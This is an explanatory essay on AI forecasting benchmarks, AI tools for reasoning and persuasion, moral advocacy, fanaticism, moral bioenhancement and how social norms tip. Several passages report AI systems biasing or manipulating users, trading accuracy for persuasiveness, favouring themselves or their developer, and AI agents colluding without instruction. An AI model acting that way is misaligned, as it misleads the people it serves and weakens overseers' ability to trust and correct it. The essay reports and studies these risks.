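AI has become better at forecasting very quickly. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) compares how well AI systems and people forecast real events. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. On Metaculus' logarithmic scale, a 20-point lead on a yes-or-no question is roughly the difference between giving the right answer a probability of 61% and giving it 50%, while a 0.26-point lead is the difference between 50.1% and 50%.

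The summer result was a statistical tie, with a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The result doesn't prove that they are equally good. Wilson's figures imply that the true difference could plausibly be anything from about six points in the bots' favour to about six in the professionals'. That range rules out a lead like the one in 2025, but not a modest one. Individual professionals also took the top four places on the leaderboard.

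Typical questions in *FutureEval Spring Results* were short-range, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. A tie on such questions is good evidence that AI can gather news and weigh it sensibly over a few months. It is much weaker evidence that AI can predict whether nuclear deterrence will hold for another fifty years, since nobody can score enough forecasts of that kind to find out who is good at them. Governments could still make good use of cheap, short-range forecasts, such as whether an outbreak will spread or a rival will sign a treaty.

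Wilson's results also show how pooling can fail. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, far more than the ten best bots did. Adding forecasters helps only if their forecasts are informative, and many bots probably make similar mistakes because they rely on the same few models.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported another tie, with several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. But the comparison relied on extrapolation, because the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Dominus (2026) also pointed out in *The Copier Line* that some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and that entrants see the market's current price,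 so they can do as well as the market by copying it. By August, none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested had reliably beaten that price, and neither had the superforecasters. On those questions, parity may mean little more than that both sides stayed close to the market.

Results from open contests are harder to dismiss. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th out of 551 in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that a bot was leading the summer 2026 Cup in August, and AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reported that AI systems had taken the top two places by September. In 2025, de Neufville doubted that AI could compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks it is close, though he works with an AI forecasting company.

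### Experiments on people who use AI

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people to answer six forecasting questions. Those who could consult a strong language model were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group, who had a weaker model that offered no forecasts. It made little difference whether the researchers had told the strong model to follow good forecasting practice or to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The model improved people's forecasts, but perhaps not by teaching them to reason well. Six questions are too few to say how far the benefit extends.

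Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* points to the Habermas Machine as a tool for deliberation. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Small groups of British participants wrote down their opinions on a political question. The system drafted several statements that might express a common position, predicted how each member would rank them, and showed the group the most promising one. The members criticized it, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and afterwards the groups were less divided.

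This is encouraging for anyone trying to negotiate a treaty. It is weaker evidence of good judgement, because a group can agree on something false. The advisers who had all read the faulty report would have agreed with each other more than independent advisers would.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand measured changes in belief more directly in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Some then had a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to that evidence, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false. Many psychologists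 had assumed that evidence couldn't change such beliefs because they served emotional needs, so this is one of the best results for any tool of this kind. However, most participants still believed their theory to some degree.

Simple labels did worse. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna and colleagues showed more than 2,000 Americans true and false political headlines, some with a verdict from ChatGPT. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts didn't make people significantly better at telling true from false. People believed true headlines less when the model labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain. Newer models would make fewer mistakes, but people could still misread an accurate statement of uncertainty.

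### When the tools mislead

A language model that can talk people out of false beliefs can also talk them into new ones. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Special training made some models up to 51% more persuasive. The models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A government or company that cared only about winning people over would therefore have a reason to choose the less accurate model. Forethought itself warns of mass-produced propaganda and of subtly biased AI companions that talk to their users for hours.

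An AI writing assistant can bias people's views without making an argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Participants given a writing assistant that favoured one side wrote more in favour of that side and also moved towards it in a later survey. Most of them didn't notice the assistant's bias.

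Language models also sometimes guess. If an AI fact-checker is right 95% of the time but sounds just as confident when it's wrong, users can't tell which answers to check. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* therefore treats both too much and too little trust in AI as problems. Forethought wants independent groups to publish tests of whether models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. Other tests would check for bias by changing a detail that shouldn't matter. For example, a tester could ask a model to judge a safety lapse at its own developer, and then the same lapse at a rival.

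A reader of Forethought's newsletter thought that some of the tools would depend on people trusting the models not to be subtly biased. The reply was that developers would partly find out by trying, and that tests would help. The reader still worried that half the public might think a perfectly fair model leaned left while the other half thought it leaned right. They suggested building a separate model with completely public training data. The worry seems reasonable, since people who distrust a model may also distrust whoever tests it.

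A further danger is that even a good AI can make a group less accurate if everyone uses it. Suppose the errors of the 100 advisers in the earlier example are independent at first. They then all start using the same assistant, and each adviser's typical error falls by half, from 20,000 to 10,000. But most of the remaining error now comes from the assistant, so the shared part has a standard deviation of 8,000 and the personal part 6,000. The error of the group's average rises from 2,000 to about 8,000, even though each adviser has become twice as accurate. These numbers are invented, but any popular tool could have this effect. Advisers could reduce it by writing down their own estimates before consulting the AI, and by using different systems.

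Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers how such errors could become permanent. Developers can check a forecasting tool against events, but philosophy has no known answers to check against, so they may train a tool on what people find convincing and end up with one that is persuasive but wrong. People may also come to rely on a mediocre tool that recommends itself over its rivals. Forethought proposes making tools open to inspection, funding developers who don't profit from engagement or political influence, and studying how a tool could drift away from the truth without anyone noticing. It still favours early adoption, arguing that some tool will gain a first-mover advantage whether or not careful people build it.

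Another worry is that people who rely on AI will lose the ability to judge for themselves. Bastani and colleagues found some evidence of this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without one, but did 17% worse on a later exam without it. A second chatbot, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of simply giving the answers, improved practice results even more and largely removed the harm. This supports Forethought's view that design details matter a great deal, though a busy official will often prefer the version that just gives the answer.

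### Coordination and collusion

Coordination tools raise a different problem, because they can do harm even when they work perfectly. Forethought describes an AI intermediary that could inspect two parties' confidential records and tell each only whether the other was keeping its side of a deal. Rival AI companies could use it to confirm that both had paused a dangerous project. But manufacturers could also use it to fix prices, and officers could use it to plan a coup. Forethought acknowledges these uses, but argues that better coordination would also help everyone else organize against the plotters. It says developers should favour versions that help defenders more than attackers, though it admits it isn't yet sure which versions those are.

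AI agents may collude without anyone asking them to. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) examines whether methods people use against cartels could work on groups of AI agents. The methods include penalties, audits and leniency for members who report the others. However, investigators may struggle to tell which agent was responsible, and an operator can easily copy or modify an agent. It also isn't clear how leniency would apply to software.

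Harmful and protective agreements can also be hard to tell apart under the law. The legal publication Lawfare warns that a joint pause by leading AI companies might violate antitrust law, even if it were meant to prevent a catastrophe. Such a pause restricts competition, as a cartel does, and it works only if each company can verify that the others have stopped. A court could make an exception for safety, but companies would then have a reason to describe ordinary collusion as a safety measure.

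Forethought also worries that a group might use tools for making binding commitments before it is wise enough to choose well, as humanity might with Bostrom's genie.

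## Changing what people value

People who reason well together can still cause a disaster if they want the wrong things. A better forecast won't persuade a voter who already accepts that a slow-moving danger will kill people in two centuries and doesn't mind. Moral advocates try to change what such people care about.

Efforts to change what people value have two aims, which are often pursued together. One is to spread values that make catastrophe less likely, such as concern for later generations. The other is to spread values that would make the future better if humanity survives, such as concern for animals. Efforts can achieve one aim without the other, since a society that cared about later generations might avoid nuclear war but keep factory farms. But the aims overlap, because an inescapable dystopia is itself an existential catastrophe.

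Preventing catastrophe may take less moral change than the voter's case suggests. The US government values a reduction in risk that saves one American life at about $10 million, based on what people will pay for their own safety. Using this figure, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) calculates that Americans should pay more than $1 trillion to cut by a tenth of a percentage point the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all, even without counting the benefits to foreigners and people not yet born. If that is roughly right, advocates might do better to explain the danger to selfish people than to try to make them kinder. Concern for later generations matters most when the danger will arrive after today's voters are dead.

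### Tomasik's estimate

In 2013 Brian Tomasik, an essayist who works on how to reduce suffering, argued that people with unusual values can often achieve more by spreading them than by preventing extinction. Nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, so governments will probably spend heavily on survival regardless of what any one campaigner does. But hardly anyone promotes an unusual value except the few people who hold it.

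His example is Bob, who wants to fill the universe with matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Most people find this future pointless or horrible. Suppose that humanity has a probability P of surviving to settle space, and that U of the N people competing to shape the future share Bob's goal. If every competitor has an equal chance of success, Bob gets his future with probability P × U/N. In his eyes, other futures are worth almost nothing by comparison. He can try to raise P or U, and because the two multiply, a 1% increase in either helps him equally. (A rise in P from 50% to 50.5% counts as 1% here.)

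Tomasik guessed that an organization with a budget of several million dollars would be lucky to improve the odds of survival by 0.1%. The same money might increase the number of people who share Bob's goal by 1%, 5% or even 10%, because there are so few of them. If Bob has 5,000 allies among 500 million competitors, 500 recruits would be a 10% increase. On these figures, spreading values does 10 to 100 times as much for Bob as preventing extinction. The advantage disappears once a movement is large. With 50 million allies, even 50,000 recruits would add only 0.1%.

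The result also depends on how little Bob values everyone else's future. Tomasik gives an ordinary future a value of E, on a scale where Bob's ideal is 1. The table compares a 0.1% increase in the chance of survival with a 10% increase in allies, starting from 5,000 allies. The gain from the new allies is scaled to 1.

| Value of an ordinary future (E) | Gain from survival | Gain from new allies |
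|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1 |

Tomasik thought E was probably below 0.001, which may be true for Bob. But someone who thinks an ordinary future is worth even a hundredth of the best one should work on survival instead. The argument therefore suits people with very demanding ideals, which most people who worry about extinction don't have.

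It also assumes that the new allies, or their successors, will still be around when someone decides what to do with the universe. The AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that converting another 10% of the world to his values would make the future less than 1% better through its effect on later values. Applying that discount would reduce the gain from new allies in the table from 1 to about 0.1. Tomasik accepted that most values fade, but he thought a single power might take control in the next few centuries and fix its values permanently. A change made shortly beforehand could then last.

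### Rivals who cancel each other out

Christiano also doubted that changing society's values over the long term was a reasonable goal, even for someone who could do it (*Against moral advocacy*, Christiano 2013). Tobias Baumann's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* explains that when one group spreads its values, its opponents respond by spreading theirs, and both may end up where they started with less money. The two groups would do better to compromise.

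Tomasik resisted this argument at first but came to find it persuasive. He now disagrees with his earlier essay to the extent that it encourages groups to fight when they would all gain from cooperating. His *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) illustrates this with two movements that are equally likely to control the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if that means eliminating most wild habitats. If victory is worth 100 to each side and defeat is worth nothing, fighting is worth 50 to each on average. But the ecologists may care most about large animals and the variety of species, so the welfarists could reduce the number of insects and leave the elephants. Each side might value that deal at 60.

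The deal works because each side gives up what it cares about least. It would not appeal to someone who values half the universe at much less than half the whole. It also needs some way to stop the stronger side from breaking its promise later. Even where courts can enforce contracts, rivals seldom make such bargains. In 2008 Ord suggested that charities for and against gun control should take the parts of their budgets that offset each other and give that money to a cause they both support. Tomasik had never heard of anyone doing it. He suspects that each side thinks its own dollars are more effective, and that some donors mainly want to show which side they are on.

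Christiano's objection applies less to advocates who help people work out what they already care about. If a campaigner uses evidence about wrongful convictions to persuade people to oppose the death penalty, even a supporter of the death penalty may be glad to be better informed. If she uses ominous music and smears, the other side loses as much as hers gains. Tomasik thinks the difference depends largely on which methods the listener would accept. He borrows a story in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he knows what he would do after taking it.

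A campaign can easily mix the two kinds of persuasion. Film from inside a factory farm shows viewers facts they may have avoided, and it also disgusts them. An advocate can also mislead people with true statements by leaving out everything that supports the other side. Presenting the best opposing argument would be a reasonable sign of good faith, though few campaigns would do it.

Baumann thinks Christiano overstates the conflict, because altruistic values are rarely exact opposites. Nobody wants to minimize everyone's welfare, for example. He adds that a committed minority can often win the least demanding reforms, such as a rule that slaughterhouses must stun animals before killing them, so advocates needn't convert all of society.

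### Who counts

In *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk* (2018), Jacy Reese Anthis argues for widening society's moral circle, the set of beings whose interests it takes into account, to include every being that can feel. He fears that future people will create vast numbers of minds very unlike their own, such as programs that mine asteroids, and let them suffer because suffering is a useful way to make them work.

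Anthis thinks the very bad futures are bad enough to bring the expected value of humanity's future close to zero, which greatly weakens the case for preventing extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the futures in which humanity survives are worth 100 and half are worth −90, so that survival is worth 5 on average. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point then adds 0.05 to the expected value. Shifting one percentage point of probability from bad futures to good ones, given survival, adds 1.9, which is 38 times as much. But if nine in ten of those futures are good, survival is worth 81 on average, and the shift adds only about twice as much as raising the chance of survival. Anthis admits that his view comes mostly from intuition.

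Some people reply that humanity should survive anyway and let wiser descendants decide what to do. Anthis answers that this assumes the descendants will be wiser, or at least decent, which is the point in dispute. He is right that survival keeps bad options open as well as good ones.

He is less convincing about how easily people can widen the moral circle. He concedes that technical research on making AI do what its designers intend is probably easier than changing society, and calls this the best argument against his position. His main reply is that few people were working to widen the circle. When he wrote, he knew of only one organization committed to it in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. That was the Sentience Institute, which he had co-founded. But if he included leading animal charities, the two causes had similar budgets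 in 2016, at about $7.5 million for animals and $6.6 million for AI.

Anthis also says that nobody tells him they like to keep their moral circle small, and Baumann saw no movement against concern for animals. But advocates for animals now have organized opponents. Italy banned meat grown from animal cells in 2023, and Florida did in 2024, though the politicians responsible said they were defending farmers and tradition. Not everyone sees moral history as progress, either. Anthis notes that many people from earlier centuries would dislike modern morality, and the economist Robin Hanson doubts that modern values are healthy.

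### Whether anyone can steer the future

In March 2025 the movement's online forum held *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), on whether extra effort should go into preventing extinction or into improving the futures in which humanity survives. Some participants thought the choice was artificial because most useful work does both. Much of the argument was about whether anyone knows how to improve the distant future.

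David Manheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argued that researchers have a fair idea of which dangers could end humanity and what might reduce them, but nobody has reliable evidence about how to guide a civilization over many centuries. Something that helps in one possible future may do harm in another, and people can't tell which they are heading for.

Nick Laing, who largely agreed, pointed out that campaigners had improved the future by changing laws and customs in their own time. His examples included the abolition of slavery, votes for women and the ban on poison gas. Baumann considers whether technology was the real cause of such changes, and whether slavery ended because industry made it obsolete. The historian Seymour Drescher has argued that the British slave trade was still profitable when Parliament abolished it in 1807, which suggests that the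 campaigners mattered. However, they were trying to stop a cruelty they could see, so their success is weak evidence that someone can choose a value today for the good it will do in a thousand years.

Another participant, Tyler John, thought AI might make the distant future easier to steer. If people could build very powerful AI agents with stable goals, whoever chose those goals could predict what the agents would try to do far into the future. Manheim replied that people first have to learn how to give such systems safe goals. He thought powerful agents with simple goals would almost certainly be a disaster.

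Later that year, Forethought tried to compare the two kinds of work. It multiplied S, the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe this century, by F, the value of the future if humanity avoids it, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. If S is 80% and F is 10%, raising F by one percentage point does eight times as much good as raising S by one. Forethought guessed that work on F is 10 to 100 times more neglected but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two differences roughly cancel. It said that if the case for work on F fails, the reason is probably low tractability.

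The low value of F is also open to doubt, for the same reason as Bob's low opinion of ordinary futures. The more valuable someone thinks the best future could be, the worse every other future looks by comparison. Forethought has a better argument, which doesn't require the best future to be especially valuable. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with an F of 1% and a 38% risk. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world was badly run. Unless people also improve how the world is run, the future they saved is worth 1.9% of the best one on average, not the 10% they might have expected.

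In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought considers a mostly great future most likely if some people come to hold roughly the right values and then bargain with the rest, so not everyone has to agree on what a good future is. Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists could accept such a compromise, but some people refuse to bargain.

### Convictions that kill

David Althaus and colleagues, in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, examine people who refuse to bargain. They define ideological fanaticism by three features: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. Strong conviction alone doesn't make someone a fanatic under this definition. Martin Luther King, for example, held radical views for his time, but he listened to evidence, worked with people of other races and rejected violence.

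Althaus and colleagues count fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including the Holocaust and the Taiping Rebellion. They attribute 69% of all deaths from mass violence in that period to fanatical actors, and less than 3% to democracies. These figures rest on their own classifications, and they acknowledge they aren't historians. A critic raised the massacre of 500,000 to a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which the United States supported in the name of freedom. The reply was that fanatical anti-communism had largely driven the killing. That may be true, but if any ideology counts as fanatical once its followers have killed enough people, the historical pattern is less informative than it looks.

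None of these atrocities came close to ending humanity, and most fanatics want their own side to live. Fanatics could still raise existential risk by making a great war more likely, since they are hard to negotiate with if they regard compromise as betrayal and hard to deter if they are certain of victory. A fanatical regime with advanced AI might also make its rule permanent. Technical work on making AI obedient would not prevent this, because an obedient AI would carry out the wishes of a ruler like Stalin.

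Some people have an alarming wish to see evil people suffer forever. Althaus and colleagues asked 1,084 people whether humanity should create hell, if it doesn't exist, to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. They counted only those who agreed, chose "forever" when asked separately how long such people should suffer, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% met all three conditions, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. If the samples were of similar size, each country's figure comes from only about 180 people, and agreeing with a statement in a survey is very different from acting on it. But asking three separate questions makes it harder to dismiss the answers as careless.

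Concern for the distant future could itself become fanatical. Someone who was certain of Bostrom's estimate that a minute cut in existential risk is worth 100 million lives, and certain that a particular group stood in the way, could conclude that killing a million people was justified. Althaus and colleagues recognize that effective altruism might go wrong in this way, which is one reason they prefer to promote the rule of law and the separation of powers. Advocates therefore have to encourage doubt and restraint along with concern, because a campaign that strengthens its followers' commitment but makes them less willing to question it may do harm even if its cause is good.

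### Drugs for better motives

The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson (2012), in *Unfit for the future*, think ordinary persuasion will be too slow. People spent most of their history in small, close-knit groups with primitive tools, and their moral instincts suit that life. *Book review* (2012), a summary of their book, says that a sense of fairness leads people to make sacrifices for those they know. But dealing with climate change or weapons of mass destruction requires sacrifices for billions of strangers.

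Persson and Savulescu also stress that it is easier to do harm than good. One person could release a virus in an afternoon, but saving as many people as it kills might take thousands of doctors and scientists. In *Moral Enhancement*, the magazine version of their article in Philosophy Now, they explain that people feel more responsible for harm they cause than for help they fail to give. People also care more about the near future and their own circle than about distant people. In villages, these instincts prevented most of the harm people could do. Today, every car journey in a rich country can warm the planet a little, but drivers don't feel that they are causing floods.

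Persson and Savulescu would keep moral education, but they point out that moral progress has been far slower than technological progress since the first great moral teachers about 2,500 years ago. Because altruism and the sense of justice are partly biological, they want scientists to look for drugs or genetic methods that could strengthen these traits, which they call moral enhancement. They think it's urgent because better education and cognitive drugs may enable more people to build terrible weapons without making those people any less willing to use them.

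The history is less discouraging than they suggest. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that human moral psychology is flexible enough to change through culture. The abolition of slavery, for example, took much less than 2,500 years once organized campaigns began, and it required no genetic change.

Existing drugs also give little reason for confidence in the plan. Early experiments suggested that a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin made people trust strangers more, but Declerck and colleagues (2020) found no such effect when they repeated the main experiment with many more participants. De Dreu and colleagues (2010) found that men who took oxytocin cooperated more with their own group and became more willing to defend it against a rival group. If that result is sound, oxytocin strengthens the small-group morality that Persson and Savulescu want people to outgrow. Crockett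 and colleagues (2010) found that a drug that raises serotonin levels made people less willing to approve of harming one person to save several. Philosophers would disagree about whether that is an improvement.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar criticizes the plan in *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous* (2015). He has argued that drugs are likely to strengthen some contributors to moral judgement and leave others alone, which could make that judgement worse overall. For example, a general who felt much more sympathy for the victims of an attack might be quicker to order a disastrous retaliation.

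Even a perfect drug would have to reach the people who want to do harm. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill, and a committed killer has the same reason to refuse a pill that would stop him wanting to. Suppose one person in a million wants to destroy humanity, or about 8,000 people worldwide. If 90% of everyone else took the drug voluntarily but only 10% of these people did, about 7,200 of them would still want to destroy humanity. A kinder public might support better safeguards against them.

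Some of those people believe they are doing right. A suicide bomber may be brave, loyal and generous to his friends, and may feel deeply the injustice done to his people. A drug that strengthened his sense of justice without weakening his certainty could make him more dangerous.

Persson and Savulescu recognize that the people who most need moral enhancement are the least likely to want it. In 2008 they suggested that a safe and effective treatment should be compulsory, and compared it to education and fluoride in drinking water. The philosopher John Harris objected that people who can't choose to do wrong are not really virtuous. Persson and Savulescu replied that someone who never considers murder because he cares about other people is as free as anyone else. They also imagined a "God Machine" that monitors everyone's thoughts and intervenes only when someone is about to commit a terrible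 crime. They accept that the machine would take away some freedom, but think preventing such crimes could be worth the loss.

If the only alternative were extinction, many people would choose the machine. But someone has to build it and decide what counts as a terrible crime. A government with that power could class rebellion as one, and after treatment nobody would want to object. A mistake in a compulsory programme for all of humanity might be permanent, which would make it an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition. The fanatics whom Althaus and colleagues describe would also want to run such a programme. Some defenders of moral enhancement insist that it must be voluntary for similar reasons, but then it would stop a potential killer only if that person chose to take the pill.

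A more modest version combines drugs with traditional methods. A man with a violent temper might take a drug that calms him enough to benefit from therapy, then use what he learns to decide how to behave. Persson and Savulescu intend biomedical treatment to supplement moral education, so showing that education also works doesn't refute their proposal. The combination makes the plan more plausible for people who want to change, and perhaps less worrying, because they continue to reflect on their values. It doesn't help with people who refuse both the drug and the therapy.

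### What teaching and argument can change

Whether moral education is too slow depends partly on how much it can achieve in an hour. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer tested this with 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes in California (*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, 2020). Some students studied the ethics of eating meat, while a control group studied the ethics of giving to charity. Each student read an article and joined a 50-minute discussion on their topic, and could also watch a related video.

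The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students, rather than asking them what they ate. Before the lesson, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure was still 52% in the control group but had fallen to 45% among students who had studied meat. In a later survey, 43% of the students who had studied meat thought it was unethical to eat meat from factory farms, compared with 29% of the others.

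In a second experiment by the same researchers, meat purchases fell by a similar amount, from 51% to 42%, while they stayed constant in a comparison group. These changes are small, but they are in how students spent their own money, which few studies of moral education have measured.

Such changes can last. Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante found that American students who heard a single talk about how meat affects the climate and their health were still buying less meat three years later. The talk appealed to self-interest as well as morality, so it's hard to know how much the moral part contributed.

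More moral education doesn't reliably improve behaviour. Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed American professors and found that 60% of ethicists thought it was wrong to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their previous evening meal, a share not clearly lower than that of the other professors. Perhaps most people change their behaviour only as much as their colleagues do, even if they know more moral arguments.

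Argument also seems less effective when people feel strongly about the subject. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) reports experiments in which campaigners talked to American voters about unauthorized immigrants. Arguments alone had no detectable effect. When the campaigners also listened without judging and exchanged personal stories, voters' attitudes toward these immigrants improved for at least four months, but only by 0.08 standard deviations. A typical voter who had such a conversation would then have a more favorable attitude than about 53% of those who hadn't. Changing a country this way would take a great many conversations, and fanatics would probably be harder to persuade than ordinary voters.

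None of these experiments was about people who don't yet exist, but Kamijo and colleagues came closer in *Negotiating with the future* (2017). They asked small groups in Japan to choose between taking more money for themselves and leaving more for later groups. Only 28% of ordinary groups chose to leave more, compared with 60% of groups in which the researchers had asked one member to speak for the later groups. The sums were small, and the speakers were following instructions. A cabinet that wanted the same benefit would have to give someone that job and keep listening to them when the sacrifices became large.

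## How norms take hold, and how cultures drift

The technician who hides a torn glove stays silent because of how she expects her colleagues and supervisor to behave, so she doesn't need moral advocacy. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri based her account of social norms on expectations like these. People follow a norm if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others think they should. Someone who loses either belief may stop following the norm, even if her own opinion of it hasn't changed.

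People are often wrong about what others believe. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that 87% of a sample of young married men in Saudi Arabia privately thought women should be free to work outside the home, but most of the men underestimated how many others agreed. The researchers told some of them the true figure, without trying to change their values, and then offered all of them a service to help their wives find jobs. About 32% of the informed men signed up, compared with 23% of the rest.

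Expectations also explain why norms can seem fixed for years and then change quickly. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how in 1978, and his reasoning applies to a laboratory with 100 staff. Suppose one person will report accidents whatever anyone else does. A second will report once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for all 99 others. The first report sets off the second, and eventually everyone reports. But if the second person needed two examples instead of one, nobody would follow the first, and the other 99 would go on hiding their accidents. A survey of attitudes would show almost no difference between the two laboratories. The economist Timur Kuran has used similar reasoning to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone.

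### A quarter of the group

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a determined minority could change a convention. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. They gained ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. Nobody could see what the whole group was doing, but every group soon settled on one name.

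The researchers then planted confederates in each group, unknown to the other members, who always used the same new name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the group, only 6% of the ordinary members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, most of the ordinary members switched, and in some groups all of them did. In one pair of groups, one extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

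*Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) explains the threshold with a simple model. Each person remembers the last 12 names that partners used and chooses the more common one. Suppose a coin toss settles ties. If 20% of the group always uses the new name, an ordinary member will occasionally meet several of these people in a short time and switch. That makes the new name slightly more common for everyone else, but the effect soon runs out, and the new name's share levels off at just over 21%. If the committed minority is 25%, the first converts raise the share to nearly 28%, the next to 29%, and the next to 30%. The share rises slowly for a while longer, then rapidly. The threshold is a committed minority of about 24.2%.

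The threshold depends heavily on the details. If people remember their last 100 partners instead of 12, the minority has to be about 40%. If they like the new name twice as much as the old one, less than 10% is enough. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) lists estimates of 10% to about 40% from other models and from studies of women in corporate leadership. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that when groups of AI language models played a similar game, it took a larger minority to overturn a name the models were initially more inclined to choose. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure.

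In a naming game, as in choosing which side of the road to drive on, nobody has a reason to care which option wins, and nobody gains by differing from everyone else. Many norms that matter for existential risk are harder to keep because people can gain by breaking them. A laboratory that hides its accidents may win more funding than an honest rival, and a government may hope to win a war by launching a surprise attack. Real campaigners also face equally committed opponents, which the confederates in the experiment did not.

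The experiment is probably a better guide to small groups than to whole countries. A quarter of a laboratory with 24 staff is six people, who might well change what the others expect if they always report their accidents, but a quarter of humanity is about two billion people. The same process can also spread bad norms. Centola and colleagues mention that the Chinese government has paid people to steer online conversations while posing as ordinary users.

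### The taboo on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that people built a norm against using nuclear weapons, and that it helps explain why nobody has used one in war since 1945. American leaders in 1945 spent little time on whether to use the bomb at all. By 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to treat nuclear weapons like any others. The minutes of a meeting that March record that they agreed the "tabu" surrounding atomic weapons would have to be destroyed, but they never managed to destroy it.

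Tannenwald credits several groups with creating the nuclear taboo. Protest movements grew after an American test in 1954 dropped radioactive fallout on a Japanese fishing boat. Countries without nuclear weapons condemned their use at the United Nations. The Soviet Union joined in partly out of self-interest, since the United States had far more bombs. Some who strengthened the norm therefore cared more about weakening an enemy than about morality.

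Scientists contributed through private meetings. In 1957, 22 of them from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in response to the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, and the Pugwash conferences have continued since. Their best-documented influence was on arms control. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista describes how American scientists used such meetings to persuade Soviet colleagues that missile defences could speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Many Soviet officials found this hard to accept, since defending their own people seemed obviously good. In 1972 the two governments agreed to limit such defences. The scientists probably made the agreement easier to reach, but the governments also had other reasons for it, including cost.

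It's harder to separate the taboo's effect from that of deterrence. Deterrence can explain why the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union, but Tannenwald concentrates on wars against countries that couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States lost 58,000 soldiers and the war in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons. But North Vietnam had nuclear-armed allies, and four scientists who studied the option for the Pentagon in 1967 concluded that using nuclear weapons there would do the United States more harm than good. Iraq had no nuclear-armed ally to protect it in 1991, but the United States was winning easily without nuclear weapons, and General Colin Powell found that seriously damaging even one Iraqi division in the desert would take a considerable number of them.

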